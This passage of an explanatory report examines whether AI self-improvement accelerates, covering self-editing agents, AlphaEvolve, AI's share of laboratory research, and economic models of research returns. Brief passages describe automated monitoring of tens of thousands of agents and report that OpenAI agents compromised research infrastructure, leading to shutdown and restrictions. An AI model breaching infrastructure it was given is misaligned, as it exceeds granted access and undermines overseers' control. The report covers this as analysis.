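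Keeping the editing part fixed reduced the gain much more here than in the earlier system, where a fixed editor still achieved most of it. This is probably because the earlier editor had detailed guidance from people and from o1, while this one started with a single sentence. A system gains more from rewriting its editing procedure when that procedure is poor. Once people had adapted the older system to the new tasks by hand, the difference between the two systems was no longer statistically significant. Self-editing therefore replaced work that people would otherwise have done, but the results were not clearly better.

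Some of the edits improved the way the system made edits. One added code to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another added a memory for notes. In one note, the system wrote that the agent from generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while the one from generation 64 was more balanced, and that it planned to combine them. Two generations later, it noted that a correction had gone too far because the agent now accepted 94% of papers, and it rewrote the criteria for rejection. OOPS could reuse code that had worked, but it kept no record of what had failed or why.

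### Whether later improvements came faster

Zhang and colleagues also tested hyperagents' ability to improve agents separately from their ability to do tasks. They took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze the editing part, and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They did the same with the starting version. The best agent's median accuracy was 63% with the hyperagents developed on the earlier tasks and 0% with the starting version.

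To find out which part was responsible, they transferred each one separately. The experienced editing part alone led to 62% accuracy and the experienced task-solving part alone to 10%, so almost all the useful experience was in the editing procedure. When they tried the same thing with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, accuracy stayed at 0%. Those agents had improved at their own tasks but were not measurably better at producing agents for a new one.

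This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems for the fourth premise, that an improved solver finds the next improvement sooner. But part of the gain again comes from the answer format. The starting agent failed to give valid grades, and accuracy can jump as soon as that problem is fixed. The experienced editor fixed it within 50 attempts, while the starting editor usually didn't. The experiment doesn't show how much better the experienced editor would be at improving an agent that already worked.

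In a second experiment, the editing part kept changing itself for 200 iterations on the grading task. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced group had a head start of 100 iterations on other tasks, for a total of 300 against 200, but the other group nearly caught up.

The two experiments suggest that the gains levelled off. With a frozen editing part, the experienced hyperagents reached 63% in 50 iterations. With four times as many iterations and freedom to keep rewriting the editing part, they reached 64%. If each improvement had made the next one easier, the longer run should have scored much higher. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder as scores rise. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that better editing at most offset the growing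 difficulty.

A limit set by the task or the language model could produce the same result. ProofAutoGrader, which people had designed for this kind of grading, scored 67% on the same test. When Zhang and colleagues started from it and added an experienced editing part, 200 iterations raised the score to 70%. On the full set of problems, the score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Scores above 64% were therefore possible, though the limit may not have been much higher.

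A better test would take editing parts from several stages of a run, such as after 0, 50, 100 and 200 iterations, and give each the same working agent and budget. Acceleration would require that the gains from one editing part to the next not shrink. The 50-attempt experiment compares only two stages, so, like the experiment with OOPS, it can show only one gain. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

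### A language model that never changes

The weights of the language model, the numbers it learned in training, stayed fixed in all these experiments. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say their system does not perform full recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents qualify to some degree if the definition requires only that an improved system be better at making the next improvement. But they rewrite only a small amount of software around the language model, which still does most of the problem-solving.

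People likewise improved their tools and methods while the brain stayed the same. Better notes and tools can bring out more of the model's ability, and the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench shows that a poor scaffold can leave much of that ability unused. Once the scaffold is good, further edits should help less. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observe that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, so self-editing agents of this kind would have even less to gain there. They expect more complex work to still require tools such as external memory.

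The Darwin Gödel Machine writes its code in Python, a general-purpose language, so its design allows an agent to rewrite the program that trains its own language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this out because training a model takes so much computation. Testing one new coding agent in their experiment cost a few hundred dollars, and a system that also changed the model would have to train each candidate before testing it.

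## AlphaEvolve and AI laboratories: speeding up the work that builds the next model

A computer can check some parts of the training process separately, for example by timing a single routine, so a laboratory can improve those parts without training a whole new model for every test. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has found improvements of this kind. One of them speeds up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

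### Evolution with a language model

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process that follows as a loop that imitates natural selection.

1. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to them. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
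3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best ones join the population and may appear in later prompts.

The system also keeps some variety among its programs, so that one early success doesn't take over. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, mentions two ways to do this. The system can evolve several populations separately, or it can keep the best program of each type, such as each length.

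AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to programs, whereas AutoML-Zero made changes at random. The programs AlphaEvolve evolves don't do the editing, unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so improving those programs doesn't make it better at writing new ones.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with the skeleton of a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradual numerical adjustment, and it rewrote how that program starts, measures its errors and corrects them. The rewritten program then found the new method. AlphaEvolve had therefore improved a search program, but only for one kind of problem, and its own search procedure stayed the same.

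Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, because mathematical problems often come with an obvious way to score solutions. Setup can take much longer for problems that lack one. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

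### Why 23% became 1%

Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's results in its own computing systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass a check that the circuit still worked correctly.

AlphaEvolve came closest to self-improvement when it sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which is a different kind of change from the 48-multiplication method. The new division made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

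The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training time. Suppose training takes 100 days and the kernel accounts for 5.3 of them, roughly the share that Google DeepMind's two figures imply. At 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes 4.3 days. The other 94.7 days don't change, so training takes 99 days. Even a kernel that took no time would save only 5.3 days.

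The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Speeding up the same kernel by another 23% would save only 0.8 days, because the kernel now takes up less of the training time. Engineers would have to find other slow parts, and it would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve it.

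A Gemini model did help to make Gemini's training faster, but on these figures each round brings the next model forward by about a day. Saving engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain was far bigger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's training. The follow-up gives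 no new figure for Gemini's total training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings have grown.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

People choose AlphaEvolve's problems, write its evaluators and install its results, so the system that improves itself is the whole laboratory, including its staff. Language models do a growing share of the laboratory's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for this share at the company.

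In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest Claude model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was lower. METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

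Part of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't speed up the next model by four years.

Anthropic gives every new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

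The 52 describes the code, not how fast Claude works or how fast Anthropic builds models. In a footnote, Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because each model started from the same code. It is good evidence that Claude improved quickly at a task with an exact score, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement came from earlier Claude models.

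### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

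According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of that work and at AL5 in none. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts the share Claude led at 1% in March, which would mean nearly all of the rise happened within five months.

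Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and notes that its own models did the rating. If those models tend to overrate Claude's role, the index will too. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its employees have, which would let them check such ratings. But even an accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

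OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar gap between activity and progress. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, even some that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running day and night provides three. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

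The agents still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown much larger, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with these measures.

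Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace are also much lower than its figures for particular tasks. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a later report from August, when Claude led 26% of the work. Anthropic said in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

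### From 52 times to less than twice

Both kinds of figure can be right because of Amdahl's law. Even if AI sped up part of a laboratory's work as much as Claude sped up the training code, which is a generous assumption, the overall gain would depend mainly on how large that part is.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share goes 3 times as fast | Overall gain if it goes 52 times as fast | Overall gain if it takes no time |
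|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 14.6 | 20 |

If AI speeds up 5% of a laboratory's work, making that share 52 times faster instead of 3 times faster adds less than two percentage points to the overall pace. If the share is half of all the work, a 52-fold speedup falls just short of doubling the laboratory's pace. An AI that did 26% of the work instantly would make the laboratory only about 1.35 times as fast.

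But this assumes that one kind of work can't replace another. In practice, a researcher who can write code cheaply might run ten rough experiments instead of thinking carefully about which one to run. METR (2026) allows for this in a note on Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Its formula for the gain in a researcher's total output is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, g is how many times as fast they now code, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. With σ = 0 it can't replace any, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β.

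The eightfold figure measures how much code people produce, not how fast they write it. If code easily replaces other work, people will also spend more of their time coding, so a speed-up of less than eightfold is enough to produce eight times as much code. If coding took up 40% of their time before AI, METR's model gives the following results.

| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Coding speed-up that yields eight times the code | Gain in total output |
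|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (with difficulty) | 29 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 2 (easily) | 4.3 | 2.3 |

The total gain hardly changes even when the coding speed-up varies a great deal. It depends much more on β, and would fall to about 1.5 if coding took up only 20% of the time. These figures also count every line of code as equally valuable. A researcher's output also differs from a laboratory's progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

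In the first table, the highest possible gain rises only from 1.05 to 2 as the share of work that AI speeds up grows from 5% to 50%, but it rises from 2 to 20 as that share grows from 50% to 95%. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then large ones, without AI ever taking over the final 5%. METR made a related criticism, that Anthropic's earlier report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

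### Two rejected papers

How far that share can rise depends on whether AI can do the parts of research that have no automatic score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model is suited to. Because the papers were unpublished, the AI agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

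They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled those the authors had started with. But the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting unusual data, and when they failed, it argued that no method of this kind could work, which its reviewer called "proof by example".

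The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but didn't start again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers might be good enough to train better research agents, but they can't tell whether this one recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

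Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had no option to report finding nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same faults, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. However, the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

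Claude agents had a very different outcome in an experiment that Anthropic describes, where they worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 total hours of work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These agents could use the score to tell which experiments worked, whereas the agents that wrote the two papers had to decide for themselves what a good result would be.

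Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that paradigm-shifting ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster progress might not require open-ended research. If people kept doing all the work that needs judgement, and that was 5% of the total, the laboratory might still become up to 20 times as fast, but it could become at most twice as fast if judgement took up half the work.

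Anthropic also thinks that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude what it would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The trend supports Anthropic's view, but Claude isn't yet better than researchers at choosing what to do next.

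### Keeping up with the agents

Checking also hasn't sped up enough. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that an automated monitor screens each action before it happens, and that a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. People could not read all of these records, so they rely on AI systems to decide which ones matter.

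OpenAI has already had to choose between speed and safety. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. The computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

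## Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster

Amdahl's law gives the gain from one round of automation, but the argument for self-rewriting is about many rounds. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and the number of computers stays the same. Each gain in software efficiency lets those computers run more copies of the AI, or run it faster, so research speeds up. But the AI makes the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than the work grows.

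### One number for two effects

Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort makes the software four times as efficient. Making it twice as efficient requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/2), or about 1.41.

In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If the AI doing the work has also become twice as fast, the doubling takes

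2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the pace stays steady, so rising difficulty doesn't by itself slow progress. At r = 2, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that any number of doublings would take less than 41 months in total.

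The model therefore predicts unlimited efficiency in under three and a half years, which is impossible. After 89 doublings, a training run that takes 5 × 10^26 operations, like the largest of 2025, would need less than one operation. So r must fall at some point, and the model is useful only until then.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reached a similar infinity with cheaper hardware instead of better software. He imagined a time when machines could match the whole community of computer scientists, and described what would follow with two equations:

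dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on machines. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community that stayed at its starting size would double x every four years, and one twice as large would double it every two years.

Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. If the laboratory spends enough to buy a second research community in a year at the starting price (R = 1), that time is 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years.

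Solomonoff didn't believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that when an infinity appears in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still considered a hundredfold growth in 11 years very likely, and compared its effect to a century of advances, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year.

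In his equations, every halving of the cost is equally hard, and money becomes working machines without delay. Growth would be slower without these two simplifications. As the halving time shrinks from years to weeks, new chips would have to come out faster than anyone can build a factory to make them.

### Chain reactions

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI's thinking gets when it uses its present thinking to improve itself. He introduced the idea by comparing it to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

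In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows why the delay between rounds matters as much as the return from each, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium.

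A reactor with k just above 1 grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. This corresponds to r = 1 in the model of software efficiency. For the doubling time to shorten, r must be greater than 1.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only with the logarithm of the work. A system that puts a million units of work into improving itself gets back about 14 units. If it adds those 14 to the million and tries again, it still gets about 14. In the second, AI systems gradually take over the world's research, and growth stays exponential but at a faster rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate. In the third, the explosion, an AI reinvests its gains so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

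His evidence for the third comes partly from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. He also repeats his 2008 argument that people have made all their progress since *Homo sapiens* appeared without improving the brain itself.

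The evolutionary evidence covers only two steps, and Yudkowsky himself calls this version of it "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence suggests that better brains didn't quickly become harder for natural selection to find. Engineers use different methods and may run out of easy improvements earlier or later than evolution did. The comparison also requires judging how large each step was, and nobody has a natural unit for that.

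### Faster minds and better minds

The model measures efficiency, which avoids choosing a unit for intelligence but leaves open whether the AI becomes more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated people runs on a computer that keeps getting faster, and everything in the simulation speeds up together, the inhabitants think the same thoughts in the same order and notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. An outsider would see them live through centuries in an afternoon without becoming more intelligent.

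The distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion makes less difference than it seems to how soon the next improvement arrives. An outsider who sets a problem on Monday and wants the answer on Tuesday can't easily tell a better thinker from one that has had 1,000 days to think. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff expected a machine with n times the capacity of a human to be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, while two scientists have to communicate through speech. If he was right, a speed explosion would tend to become an intelligence explosion too.

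Hutter's distinction matters more when the researcher needs something from the outside world, such as the result of a drug trial, because thinking faster won't make it arrive sooner.

### Why good ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that research slows down. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that having machines do the research won't help much, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain.

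Thorstad allows that AI might progress quickly for a while, but argues that no one has shown it could accelerate for long enough to surpass people as far as people surpass mice. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

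Thorstad also criticises the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, was not much better at design than an average person but produced something vastly more important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

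Thorstad's figures for computer chips are less clear evidence of a slowdown than they seem. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up Moore's law, a doubling of chip capacity about every two years, only by putting in far more labour and capital. Capacity doubled about 21 times while effort doubled a little over four times, so r, the number of capacity doublings per doubling of effort, was around 5. If each gain in capacity had sped up chip research in proportion, progress would have accelerated strongly despite the falling productivity. It didn't, because faster chips did only a small part of the design work for the next ones, and people still had to build the factories.

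He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains. But a linear gain can be large, depending on the scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so if the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Self-improvement depends on how much faster an AI with a higher score does research, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

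METR has tested more directly whether AI agents run out of ideas, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. According to the technology news site The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on one of the later records. The agents found some speedups at little cost, but their progress roughly stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars.

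*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, and working longer doesn't extend its reach. A better model would reach higher branches, so progress might come in a burst with each new model. Whether the bursts grow depends on how many more improvements each new model can reach.

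### Estimates of r

Thorstad also argues that hardware can't improve overnight, because people have to mine materials, build plants and generate power. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) avoid this objection by assuming that hardware doesn't improve at all. They ask whether AI systems that could do all AI research would speed up progress through software alone.

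They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They use the number of researchers in a field as a rough measure of effort. Across several areas of computing, they find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They conclude that the first fully automated researchers might produce far better AI within months.

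More recent figures leave a wide range for r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much less computing power AI methods need each year to reach a given level of ability. Research effort has also grown, with staff at leading laboratories increasing by a factor of two to three a year and the world's supply of AI chips by a factor of 3.3. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for effort.

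| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (the largest runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (an earlier estimate for the main stage of training) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, while at the top it would take about 0.6 times as long. Better data could narrow the range, but laboratories publish little about how much computing power they have used since 2024, and staff numbers include many people who aren't researchers.

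A harder problem is that laboratories gained researchers and computers at the same time. If much of the progress came from running more experiments, an estimate based on staff alone attributes too much of it to the researchers. For a laboratory with a fixed number of computers, r would then be lower than estimated.

### A thousand researchers and one computer

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000, they would all have to share the same machines.

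How much this would hold them back depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In a standard economic formula, if the amount of research labour grows by a factor of L and computing power stays fixed, research effort grows by a factor of

[s × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here s is labour's initial share of spending, and σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a leading model. With s at one third, the effect of 1,000 times as much labour depends heavily on σ.

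| How easily labour replaces experiments (σ) | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (with difficulty) | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 (easily) | 126 times |

Nobody knows which row is closest. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A randomised experiment that gave research teams different amounts of labour and computing power would give stronger evidence, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could start by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

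Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck by arguing that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. In the best case, efficiency gains increase the number of experiments as fast as the number of researchers, and the bottleneck disappears.

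This works only if experiments can stay the same size. Improvements have been much larger for big training runs than for small ones, so researchers who tested only small models might miss them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computing power used for training limits how much better algorithms can help, so ability would stop growing if that power did. But they also suggest that researchers with fixed computing power would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale, as academics already do. Laboratories have looked for methods that suit large computers because their own computers kept getting larger.

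### A threshold of 15%

The simple model assumes that research goes twice as fast whenever software becomes twice as efficient. Cunningham and eight other economists replace this assumption with two measurable links: better software makes models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

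One estimate measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In past data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and the estimate assumes that doubling the software's efficiency adds the same. It also assumes that doubling research effort doubles efficiency (r = 1), because both have roughly tripled each year. Progress would then accelerate only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubled research effort, a threshold of about 15% more effort for each point.

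Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the question is whether Anthropic's research becomes 15% more productive when it adopts the newer model. No study has measured this, so Cunningham and colleagues use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. That is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

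Their figures also fit into the simple model. At 9% a point, doubling the software's efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5. Without more people or computers, a first doubling that took 12 months would be followed by a second that took 16 months and a third that took 22. Laboratories have avoided this slowdown by hiring staff and buying chips.

But the conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and Anthropic's own later report estimated the overall speed-up at less than twofold. But the newest estimate of the rate of software progress is much higher than the one they used. If research effort triples each year, different combinations of these inputs give the following times for each doubling, relative to the one before.

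| Yearly growth in software efficiency | If AI has made research 2 times as fast | If AI has made it 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 0.94 |

Only the last combination makes progress accelerate, and it requires high values for both inputs. The table supports their conclusion, but by a smaller margin than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

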